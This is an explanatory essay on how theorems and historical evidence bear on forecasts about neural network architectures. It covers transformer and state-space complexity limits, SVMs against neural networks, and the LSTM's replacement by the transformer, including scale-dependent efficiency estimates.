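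*Perceptrons* probably did more to keep newcomers out of neural network research in the 1970s than to drive researchers away in the 1960s. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s, wrote of the book's "dampening effects". But research continued, especially in Europe and Japan.

### A transformer that answers in one pass

Theorems about present designs use circuit theory. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each turn some bits into one bit, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1, so it is a perceptron with equal weights. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by threshold circuits whose depth stays the same as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

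Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that it uses a few more bits to store each number each time the input doubles in length. A transformer layer handles all positions at once, and a threshold circuit of fixed depth can do its arithmetic, so a circuit of fixed depth can also compute a fixed stack of layers.

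Keeping track of swaps probably lies outside TC⁰. Suppose five cups each hold a different ball. If someone swaps the contents of cups 1 and 3, and then of cups 3 and 5, the ball that started in cup 1 ends in cup 5. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends in cup 3. A recurrent network can follow any number of swaps by storing the current arrangement, one of 120 possible, and updating it after each swap. A parallel machine can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. But the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, and TC⁰ only includes computations that take a fixed number of rounds.

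The limit depends on the conjecture TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which holds that a fixed depth is not enough for every problem in NC¹, the class that allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. In January 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) still described the conjecture as widely believed but unproven. Complexity theory has moved fast since then. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reported in late November that both Anthropic and OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about arithmetic circuits, but that result does not settle whether TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

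Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their theorem concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. A model with many layers may handle every list of swaps that a user would type. They also suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, the weakness comes from the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train, and a rival without the weakness might be slower to train.

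### Recurrent layers with the same limit

State-space models, which are recurrent, seemed to avoid this limit. They use a simplified update that lets training run in parallel. The new state is A × (old state) + B × (input), where A and B are tables of numbers. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that the common versions also fall within TC⁰. In Mamba, the best-known of these models, A multiplies each number in the state by its own factor and never moves values between positions. A circuit of fixed depth can compute products of ordinary numbers, which are the same in any order, whereas the result of a series of swaps depends on their order.

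They then trained small models to report the running result of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. A simple recurrent network with one layer learned to do this at any length. Transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, even on an easier task that is in TC⁰. Either these architectures can't express a fixed-depth solution to the easier task or training fails to find one, and in both cases the practical limit is tighter than the proven one.

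Merrill and colleagues fixed this with a small change. They let the whole table A depend on the input, and a single layer then learned the task and could still run largely in parallel. Later designs get a similar result more efficiently. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) notes that linear recurrent networks can track state if their update tables are allowed to have negative eigenvalues, which means that an update can reverse the sign of some combination of the stored numbers. For example, swapping two numbers leaves their sum unchanged but reverses the sign of their difference.

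### A memory of fixed size

A different theorem applies to every model whose state has a fixed size, including LSTMs, and does not rely on an unproven conjecture. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) considers the task of reading a random text and then repeating it. After the model reads the text, its state contains all the information it has about that text. A state of b bits has 2^b possible values, and the model must produce the same output for any two texts that leave it in the same state. It can therefore repeat at most 2^b different texts correctly.

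In one example, the state holds 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so the state has room for about 2,050 random tokens. With one more token, the model can repeat fewer than one in 40,000 texts of that length. Ordinary prose is more predictable than random tokens, so more of it fits, but there is still a limit.

A transformer avoids the problem because its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues showed that two layers are enough to copy a text. The model takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same run of tokens in the original and outputs whatever came next. This works unless the same run occurs twice in the original.

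In their experiments, the best fixed-state model needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When they trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost at once, while that of the transformers declined gradually. The theorem can't explain this gap, because the fixed-state models had ample memory for the task they failed to learn. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits.

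The most useful result for a forecaster came from language models that other groups had already trained. When the prompt included a phone book, Pythia transformers looked up numbers much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba predicted ordinary text with lower error. Someone comparing the two by a scaling law for average error would have missed Mamba's weakness at lookup.

### Ways round the limits

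Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output, as chatbots do. Such a model can write down the arrangement of the five balls after each swap, so at each step it only has to read the last arrangement and apply one more swap. A thousand swaps take about 5,000 tokens, and the amount of step-by-step computation grows with the number of swaps. The architecture does not have to change, but the answer takes longer.

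The extra tokens have to carry results forward to take a transformer beyond TC⁰. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) examines blank filler tokens, which give a model more room to compute in parallel but no additional steps in sequence. With enough of them, a transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰ but, by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, none outside it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model also stays within TC⁰ when its chain of thought is below a certain length. The paper's test problem, which most theorists believe lies outside TC⁰, is to determine whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. An ordinary search program solves it by querying the model only about whether particular links exist, which takes at most 10,000 queries for 100 points.

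Adding a different type of layer is another way around a limit. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) defines a task called state-based recall, in which a model has to follow a series of changes and then use the result to look something up. Programs do this whenever they update a variable and then use it to pick an item from a list. Under standard conjectures, neither a pure transformer nor a purely recurrent model of the kind tested can solve the task, but a hybrid model can. For a related task, *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) constructs a hybrid in which a recurrent layer keeps the running state and attention uses it to find the right token. Trained hybrids seem to divide the work similarly, since *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that their linear-attention layers help build the query that full attention uses to search the text.

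### When a proof is a useful signal

A theorem about an architecture applies only under its assumptions, so its value to a forecaster depends on how hard it is to drop one of them. In 1969 that meant adding a hidden layer, and although such a network was easy to draw, nobody could train it. The theorems did not show how long that would remain true. The record of failed attempts at Stanford and elsewhere justified low expectations for the next few years. Dismissing neural networks permanently also required believing that no training method existed, and Minsky and Papert had only their intuition to support that.

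The limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass was always weak evidence that transformers were a dead end, because letting a model write out its steps required no new architecture. The limit was better evidence about how people would use transformers, since hard problems with many dependent steps were likely to need long written reasoning.

The copying theorem is the strongest of the three as a forecast. Writing out intermediate steps does not help a fixed-state model, because it can't write down what its state has already lost, and a larger state only moves the limit. A model can avoid the limit by keeping or rereading the text, but it then gives up the fixed memory that made the design efficient. In 2024 this was a good reason to doubt that purely recurrent models would replace the transformer on tasks that need exact recall, but no reason to doubt that recurrent layers would come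 back alongside attention, since even a small share of attention layers restores most of the missing recall.

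## Neural networks against support vector machines: a stronger method hidden by small data

Most machine learning researchers left multi-layer neural networks for the support vector machine in the 1990s, even though nobody had proved a theorem against them and banks were using them to read checks. Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, worked on both methods. Yann LeCun built convolutional networks there, and Vladimir Vapnik worked on the theory behind the support vector machine.

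### How a support vector machine works

A support vector machine turns each example into a list of features using formulas that don't change during training. Such features help with XOR, which a single layer can't compute from the two inputs alone but can compute if it is also given their product. Weights of 1 on each input and −2 on the product, with a threshold of 0.5, give the right answer in all four cases. These numbers also worked for XOR with a hidden unit, because the product is 1 exactly when that unit switches on. But a person chose the product in advance, whereas a neural network has to learn what its hidden units should detect.

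With those weights the four sums are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the two classes. A threshold of 0.9 leaves two of the examples only 0.04 from the boundary, measured in the space of the three features, so a slightly different input could land on the wrong side. The support vector machine picks the boundary farthest from its nearest examples. For XOR the best threshold is 0.5, which puts all four examples 0.20 away.

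Let f be an example's features and let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Training finds the weights w and threshold θ that minimize |w|² while keeping y(w·f − θ) ≥ 1 for every example. The nearest examples then lie at a distance of 1/|w| from the boundary, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. Real classes overlap, so practical versions let some examples break the condition, with a penalty that the user sets. Only the examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it affect the result, and these are called the support vectors.

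Useful lists of features can be enormous. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 307,000 products of two pixels and about 2.5 trillion products of five. The kernel trick avoids writing them out. For each pair of examples, training needs only the sum of the products of their matching features, and for some lists a short formula gives that sum directly. Suppose an input has two numbers, a and b, and the features are a², b² and √2ab. For the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1), multiplying the matching features and adding the results gives 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. Doing the same with the original inputs and then squaring the sum gives the same answer, (3 + 2)² = 25. For the image, taking the fifth power instead of the square covers all 2.5 trillion products of five pixels with almost no extra computation.

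Vapnik invented the widest-margin method in the 1960s. Isabelle Guyon recalls in *Data Mining History* that her husband, Bernhard Boser, programmed it at Bell Labs in the three months before they moved to Berkeley. Vapnik suggested adding products of features, and Guyon proposed the kernel trick. Vapnik resisted at first because the trick came from a competing team at his old institute in Russia.

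### Why researchers preferred it

A support vector machine's training problem has a single best value. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, a joint abstract by LeCun, Bengio and colleagues, contrasts the support vector machine's quadratic objective with the non-convex objective of neural networks. A quadratic objective of this kind is shaped like a bowl, so the search reaches the bottom from any starting point. A non-convex objective can have many valleys, and networks that start from different random weights can end up in different ones. Two laboratories with the same data and settings would therefore get the same support vector machine but probably not the same network.

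Support vector machines also took less skill to use. The user chose a kernel and a few settings, while a network's developer had to choose the layers, their sizes, the initial weights and the size of each training step. Network developers also had little software to help them. LeCun told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that in the late 1980s he had to program everything from scratch.

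Support vector machines also had the better theory. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) traces the method to a theory that was purely mathematical from the late 1960s until the 1990s. Statisticians could relate the method to their own work. *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment* (2013) describes Vapnik's presentation of it at a 1996 conference, and presents the comparison with a standard statistical method as a way across a "major divide" between statisticians and computer scientists.

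LeCun told Mitchell that it is "completely wrong methodologically" to drop a better-performing method just because theory doesn't cover it. He had a personal stake, and a preference for methods covered by theory was more reasonable for researchers who couldn't get neural networks to work themselves.

In a well-known remark in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) wrote that the organisers of NIPS, the field's main conference, had pointed out in 2000 that "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance and "support vector machines" was positively correlated. The paper gives no figures and cites no record of the organisers' statement, so this is second-hand evidence. The correlation also doesn't show that reviewers objected to the term "neural networks", since weaker papers may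 have used it more often.

### What fixed features cost

The kernel trick requires a similarity for every pair of training examples. For 60,000 examples, the full table has 3.6 billion entries and takes up about 14 gigabytes at four bytes each. For a million examples, it has a trillion entries and takes up 4 terabytes, or 2 terabytes if the program stores each pair only once. A program can compute entries as it needs them, but this is slower. Training a neural network requires no such table, and one pass through ten times as many examples takes about ten times as long.

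However, the table can't explain the outcome at ImageNet, because support vector machines won the first two contests on a dataset of 1.4 million images. Without a kernel, a support vector machine can work directly on a list of features and needs no table, but somebody has to design good features. *A brief history of AI* (2021) notes that most of the best methods before deep networks relied on hand-crafted features.

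Fixed features were the more serious limit. A network with several layers can learn to detect edges, then combinations of edges, then objects, but a support vector machine learns only the last layer of weights. With a kernel, it measures how similar a new picture is to each support vector, then classifies the picture by a weighted sum of those similarities. LeCun (2006) called such machines "glorified template matchers" and predicted that they would not solve perception. In *EndtoEnd Learning*, LeCun (2008) granted that they were very useful but repeated the prediction.

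Many vision researchers disagreed. LeCun told Mitchell that in 2011 he submitted a paper on labelling every pixel of an image to the main computer vision conference. His convolutional network matched the best results and ran 50 times faster than its closest rival. All three reviews were very negative, and one objection was that he could have built the features by hand.

### The two bets

In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik made two bets, which Hinton later recounted. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand, in terms of conditions and bounds, why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, but added that he would still win if he worked it out himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. The two men were colleagues and both contributed to *Comparison of learning algorithms for handwritten digit recognition*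 (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995).

Each man lost the bet he had proposed. Nobody had the theory by 2000, and researchers still disagree about how much of it exists. A 2026 Alignment Forum post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, calls the understanding of how training produces capable networks very rudimentary. *Position*, a 2025 paper, argues that long-standing bounds can already explain why large networks do well on new examples.

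As for Vapnik's bet, Simard et al. at Microsoft set a record with a convolutional network in 2003, and LeCun (2009) still listed commercial uses of such networks, including NCR's check-reading machines. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports that in 2015 Vapnik acknowledged deep learning's impressive performance on practical problems but said it had the flavour of brute force.

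Neither bet concerned the size of computers or datasets, which in Hinton's view decided the matter.

### Hinton's diagnosis and the 2012 contest

Hinton later argued that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Developers had also chosen poor initial weights, typically too small. The 2012 ImageNet contest offers a rough check on the figures for computer speed and dataset size.

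The dataset that impressed LeCun when he arrived at Bell Labs in 1988 had about 7,000 handwritten digits. The ImageNet contest had 1.4 million images, about 200 times as many, which fits Hinton's estimate. The estimate fits less well if the comparison starts with MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits by 2000, which had 60,000 training examples. ImageNet was 23 times as large, and with 1,000 categories instead of ten, it had fewer images per category. But its photographs were far more varied than digits.

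Simard and colleagues estimated that hardware had become about 30 times faster in the eight years before their paper. Understanding AI reports that AlexNet's two GPUs trained it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. Multiplied together, these gains make training several thousand times faster, not counting improvements in ordinary processors after 2003. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three developers, says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his main doubt beforehand was whether they had enough compute.

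In 2012, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 85% of the test images, compared with about 75% for the 2011 winner. The 2011 winner had barely improved on the 2010 one.

Poor initial weights explain only part of the difficulty of training many layers. Backpropagation multiplies the correction signal by some factor at every layer, and if each factor is a quarter, only 1/16,384 of the signal is left after seven layers. Larger initial weights help, and so do neurons that pass positive sums on unchanged, because they don't shrink the signal when active. LeCun gives much of the credit to these neurons and to proper normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a suitable range.

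The contest doesn't show how much each change contributed, because data, speed and units all changed together. A new architecture is an unlikely explanation, since AlexNet's architecture differed so little from that of LeCun's 1998 network.

### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Before 2012, Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio thought that very deep networks needed layer-by-layer pretraining before backpropagation could train them. In this method, the first layer learns from unlabelled examples, often by compressing each one and trying to reconstruct it. The second layer then learns the same way from the first layer's outputs, and so on. Finally, developers add a classifier and train the whole network on labelled examples.

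LeCun told Mitchell that NIPS refused to host a workshop on deep learning that he and his colleagues proposed in 2007, so they held an unofficial one, and hundreds of people came. They had adopted the name "deep learning" partly because people mocked "neural nets". LeCun thinks the workshop marked the field's rebirth.

Pretraining proved unnecessary when labels were plentiful. Slides by LeCun (2013) described ordinary supervised training as the method in most practical speech and image systems, and recommended pretraining when labelled examples were scarce. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) points out that the record-setting network of 2003 had already done without pretraining, but that network had few layers, so it could not show whether deeper ones needed it. The mistaken theory that deep networks needed pretraining still helped, because it gave researchers a reason to work on them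 before they had enough labelled images.

### What a forecaster could have seen in 2000

Supporters of any losing method can say that it only needs more data or faster computers. Good results on handwritten digits were not enough to identify a future winner, because capsule networks also did very well on digits before they failed on ImageNet.

MNIST, the main digit benchmark, could hardly separate neural networks from support vector machines. Simard and colleagues compared error rates on its 10,000 test images, combining their own results with published ones. Some systems also trained on distorted copies of the digits. Simple distortions shift, rotate or skew a digit, and elastic ones warp it to imitate the wobble of a hand.

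| Method | Distorted copies in training | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | None | 1.6% |
| Two-layer network | Simple | 1.1% |
| Two-layer network | Elastic | 0.7% |
| Support vector machine, standard | Simple | 1.4% |
| Support vector machine, best variant | Simple | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Simple | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Elastic | 0.4% |

The best support vector machine and the new convolutional network tied when both used simple distortions. The convolutional network's record error rate of 0.4%, 20 fewer mistakes than the tied score, came with elastic distortions, which the table does not include for support vector machines. The clearest result is that richer training data cut the two-layer network's errors by more than half.

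Check reading was stronger evidence for neural networks. According to Understanding AI, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States, so networks worked outside the laboratory when they had small images and plenty of labels. But attempts to use them on larger and more complex images had gone badly, and a sceptic could fairly have called check reading a niche.

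A forecaster could also have asked whether the missing resource was getting cheaper. Expert systems needed the time of trained people, which was not getting cheaper. Neural networks needed computing power, and a 30-fold gain every eight years would make computers about 1,000 times faster in 16 years. Someone who believed in 1995 that networks needed 1,000 times as much computing power would have predicted a breakthrough in about 2011. The weakness of this method is that nobody in 1995 had established how much more computing power networks needed. Labelled data followed no such trend. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, calculated that student helpers would take more than 18 years to label the images. She finished in about two years only because Amazon had launched an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

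Better evidence came after 2000. LeCun's slides from 2006 report that, on images of objects, a support vector machine had an error rate of 11.6% and a convolutional network had one of 5.8%. LeCun was testing his own method, but the gap was much wider than on digits, and the task was closer to the one that mattered.

Researchers in 2000 could easily have trained both methods on 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 handwritten digits and compared how fast the errors fell. If the networks' errors had fallen faster, that would have supported the claim that networks needed more data, although the trend might not have held for photographs.

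## Recurrent networks: why the LSTM lost to the transformer

Two of the LSTM's handicaps were visible before the transformer won. Recurrent networks have trouble learning from distant words, and they have to process a text in order during training. Researchers compared how fast the two architectures' errors fall as compute grows only years later. Their experiments suggest that the transformer's advantage also increases with compute.

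### The vanishing gradient

The simple recurrent networks of the 1980s and 1990s computed each state from the previous state and the current input:

new state = tanh(W × old state + U × input)

W and U are tables of weights, which stay the same at every step, and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1991 that a recurrent network of finite size can simulate a general-purpose computer if it stores numbers with unlimited precision. But recurrent networks, like multi-layer perceptrons, were difficult to train.

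Suppose a recurrent network's answer depends on a word it read 100 steps earlier. Backpropagation computes how much a small change in the state at that word would alter the final state. If the state is a single number and we ignore tanh, each step multiplies the change by the same weight, so 100 steps multiply it by the weight to the power 100. A weight of 0.9 leaves about 0.00003 of the change, and a weight of 0.99 leaves about 0.37. A weight of 1.1 makes the change about 14,000 times larger. Including tanh can only shrink these results, because its slope is never more than 1.

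Researchers call the first problem the vanishing gradient and the last the exploding gradient. *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) explains that exploding gradients are fairly easy to handle because the training program can scale down any correction above a set size. Scaling up doesn't cure vanishing gradients. With a weight of 0.9, a word five steps back still contributes 59% of its signal, so the total correction is a normal size but comes almost entirely from recent words, and the network learns short-range patterns but misses long-range ones.

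### The memory cell

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in the mid-1990s to fix this. It keeps its long-term memory in cells, and each cell changes by addition:

new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × new content

output = output gate × tanh(new cell)

Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes at every step from the current input and its own previous output. Suppose a cell holds 0.80, the forget gate is 0.99, the input gate is 0.02 and the new content is −0.50. The cell then holds 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.02 × (−0.50) = 0.782, so it has kept almost all of its previous value.

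Along this path, each step multiplies a change in the earlier cell state only by the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.99, 37% of the signal survives 100 steps, and the network can learn when to keep the gate that high. The first LSTM had no forget gate, so the factor was exactly 1. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) report in *LSTM* that a later paper introduced the gate so that the network could clear its memory.

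The forget gate partly brought back the vanishing gradient problem. Jozefowicz and colleagues point out that the usual small random weights start the gate at about 0.5, which leaves less than a millionth of the gradient after 20 steps. Adding a constant of 1 or 2 before the gate's squashing function starts it at 0.73 or 0.88 instead, which leaves 0.2% or 8%. Others had recommended this in 2000, but many practitioners in 2015 had not heard of it, and some may have blamed the architecture for problems caused by a bad starting value.

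### One step at a time

The memory cell left the computation sequential. An LSTM can't compute its gates at step 500 until it has the output of step 499. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 successive rounds of computation, and backpropagation takes another 1,000 in reverse. A GPU can process many texts at once and do the arithmetic within each round in parallel, but adding GPUs doesn't reduce the number of rounds.

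A 12-layer transformer processes a text in 12 sequential steps, whatever the text's length, because each layer handles all positions at once. This only works when the whole text is available, as it is in training. When a transformer writes new text, it has to produce one token at a time, as an LSTM does.

Long chains also take a lot of memory, so developers cut them. Jozefowicz and colleagues ran backpropagation over 35 steps at a time. They passed the state on to the next stretch of text, but the training signal stopped at the cut. An LSTM trained this way got no direct correction for forgetting something it needed from more than 35 words back, however well its cells preserved the signal.

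Training compute doesn't capture this handicap, because two models can use the same number of operations and take very different amounts of time. Historical data hint at its effect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to the transformer's larger size, and 21% to better use of weights and data. The paper notes that it may underestimate the transformer's benefit if the design made it easier to use large amounts of compute. Parallel training would have had that effect, though the data can't show that it was the reason developers built larger models.

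### Three searches for a better LSTM

The LSTM's parts looked improvised, and several groups tried to improve the design. Greff and colleagues made eight variants of the standard version, each with a single change, such as removing one gate. They tested all nine versions on recorded speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. For each version and task, they tried 200 random combinations of settings, such as the size of the training steps. The 5,400 runs took about 15 years of processor time.

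None of the eight changes improved results significantly. Removing either the forget gate or the function that squeezes the cell's value before output clearly worsened results on all three tasks. Two simplifications, including setting the input gate equal to 1 minus the forget gate, did not measurably worsen results. The size of the training steps explained more than two-thirds of the variation in performance. The networks were small, with 20 to 200 memory blocks per layer, and none of the tasks was language modelling.

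Jozefowicz and colleagues searched much more widely. Their program kept a list of the 100 best architectures, starting with only the LSTM and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative from 2014. It repeatedly picked one, changed some of its operations at random and tested the result. Each new design first had to memorise five symbols and repeat them in order. About 1,000 of the 10,000 designs the program tried passed, and it then tested each of those with an average of 220 combinations of settings. The test tasks were adding and subtracting numbers hidden among distracting characters, predicting computer-generated XML code, and predicting words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words of English.

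The search found a design that beat both the LSTM and the GRU on some tasks but not all. A variant of the LSTM did best when the networks used dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation. Raising the starting value of the LSTM's forget gate closed its gap with the GRU, so changing one constant helped about as much as switching to a new architecture.

In July 2017, a month after the first transformer paper, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom compared the LSTM with two newer cells that had better published results, and tuned every design equally carefully (*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*). One of the newer cells was the recurrent highway network, which processes each word through several layers before passing the state on. The other was found by an automated search (NAS, for neural architecture search). The table gives each design's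 perplexity on the Penn Treebank. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

| Cell | Best earlier result at a similar size | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM moved from last to first. It also did best on a second collection of text, twice as large, and roughly tied with the highway network on a third. Melis and colleagues conceded that their set-up might have favoured the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM. They described the three cells as "closely matched". They estimated that a perplexity gap of 1.0 was too large to be noise, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the NAS cell is real but small.

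### Whether the plateau was a warning

By the middle of 2017, a forecaster could have known that years of work and thousands of automatically generated designs had hardly improved on the LSTM, a cell from the 1990s. This did not necessarily mean that recurrent networks were finished.

LSTM designs had plateaued, but results kept improving. Between 2014 and 2017, better training methods cut the perplexity of LSTMs with 24 million weights on the Penn Treebank from 78.4 to 58.3. A forecaster who looked at the scores would have thought LSTMs were still advancing.

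The searches also could not have found the transformer. Every candidate that Jozefowicz and colleagues generated took in a state and a new input and passed on a new state, so all 10,000 were recurrent networks. The language benchmarks were so small that much of the competition was about avoiding memorisation. When Gundlach and colleagues later trained LSTMs on a large collection of web text, the dropout settings that Melis and colleagues had recommended raised the error to 6.5, from 5.9 without dropout.

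The transformer has also had a plateau. Gundlach and colleagues built an early-style transformer by reversing four later changes to the design and its training. Estimates for each change separately implied that the modern version would be about 3.6 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The two versions' scaling laws had almost the same exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. New variants of the LSTM also brought small returns before it was replaced, yet the transformer has remained dominant for years under similar conditions.

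The plateau did support a narrower forecast, that any large improvement would have to come from something other than a better cell, and this was correct. But forecasters could not tell from the plateau what the alternative would be or when it would arrive. Nor could they tell how the designs would scale, because each search compared them within a narrow range of sizes.

### The transformer's gain at different scales

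Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure directly how LSTMs and transformers scale, in a study that first appeared in November 2025 and has since been revised. Their single-layer LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million weights, and their transformers had 1.6 to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate at 11 model sizes for each family. Together, the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an error 3.4 above the floor of 1.9, and 29 times as much to reach an error 2.5 above it. Models with these errors are poor by current standards, with perplexities of about 200 and 80. According to the fitted curves, the gap was about 77-fold at the compute of leading models in 2017.

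Even the middle figure probably involves some extrapolation. According to the published formula, an LSTM would need around 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the lower error, but the largest LSTM in the experiment used roughly 10^17.

### Why different exponents make the gain grow

One invention can be worth 10 times as much compute at one scale and 1,000 times at another. Suppose, in round numbers, that the old method has an exponent of 0.05 and the new one 0.10. Using 10 times as much compute multiplies the new method's error above the floor by 10^(−0.10), or 0.79. The old method needs 100 times as much compute for the same improvement, because 100^(−0.05) is also 0.79. If the new method starts with a tenfold advantage, the two methods reach equal error with the following amounts of compute.

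| Old method's compute (FLOP) | New method's compute for the same error (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^15 | 10 |
| 10^18 | 10^16 | 100 |
| 10^20 | 10^17 | 1,000 |

Nobody has to invent anything between the first row and the last. To get the general rule, let g be the gain and set the two errors equal:

A_old × C^(−α_old) = A_new × (C/g)^(−α_new)

Solving for g gives

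g = k × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where k is a constant that depends on the two starting levels. With the round numbers, the power is 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, so 100 times more compute makes the gain ten times larger. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, it is 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28, so every tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 1.9 times larger. If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale.

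The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers, over which Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain.

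### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, and added estimates for other changes, including how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most extra compute on size. With ten times more compute, developers would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times more text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The 2020 split gets further from the best one as compute grows, so the gain from correcting it also depends on scale.

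| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer on the 2020 recipe | 352 | Grows with compute |
| From the 2020 recipe to the 2022 one | 3.7 | Grows with compute |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | Constant |
| All together | About 3,360 | |

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared their logarithms. On that measure, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, and the switch to the transformer alone accounts for 72%. At 10^16 FLOP, the combined gain from all the changes might be only about 20-fold.

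The mixture-of-experts figure may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies that found larger gains at larger compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates disagree, but either would raise the share of progress that depends on scale.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

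Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain, about 6.5 times the reconstruction's figure. They instead collected the results of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, recorded each model's size, training data and date, and fitted a scaling law in which weights and data become more effective every year. Their preferred version of the law implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months.

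The headline figure is very sensitive to that rate. Ho and colleagues gave that figure for 2014 to 2023, and halving every 8.4 months for nine years yields a gain of about 7,400-fold. A gain of 22,000-fold requires a halving time of about 7.5 months. The 95% interval for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years gives gains from about 17 million-fold down to 190-fold. A 6.5-fold shortfall is well within that range, so it doesn't need a special explanation.

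Ho and colleagues themselves called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation. They had not observed a gain even half that size in their data, and they warned that some innovations help only at large scale. Versions of their model in which exponents varied fitted the data about as well. Historical records were therefore not enough to determine whether progress depended on scale, which is a good reason to run controlled experiments.

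The two studies disagree more seriously about the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated its gain over earlier designs at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 46, for the compute of the largest models in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a gain of hundreds of times at lower compute. Gundlach and colleagues say their 77-fold figure for 2017 is close to a 60-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues, but this seems to be a mix-up. Ho and colleagues quote a 61-fold figure from a study of translation by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, but their own estimate is 7.2-fold.

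Neither study included large LSTMs, so neither number is strong evidence about them. Ho and colleagues' formula lowers the transformer's error by a fixed percentage, which keeps the gain nearly constant across scales, falling only from 7.2 to 6.6 when compute drops a thousandfold. Gundlach and colleagues let the data determine how the gain changes with scale, but their data cover only tiny models.

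### How far to trust the extrapolation

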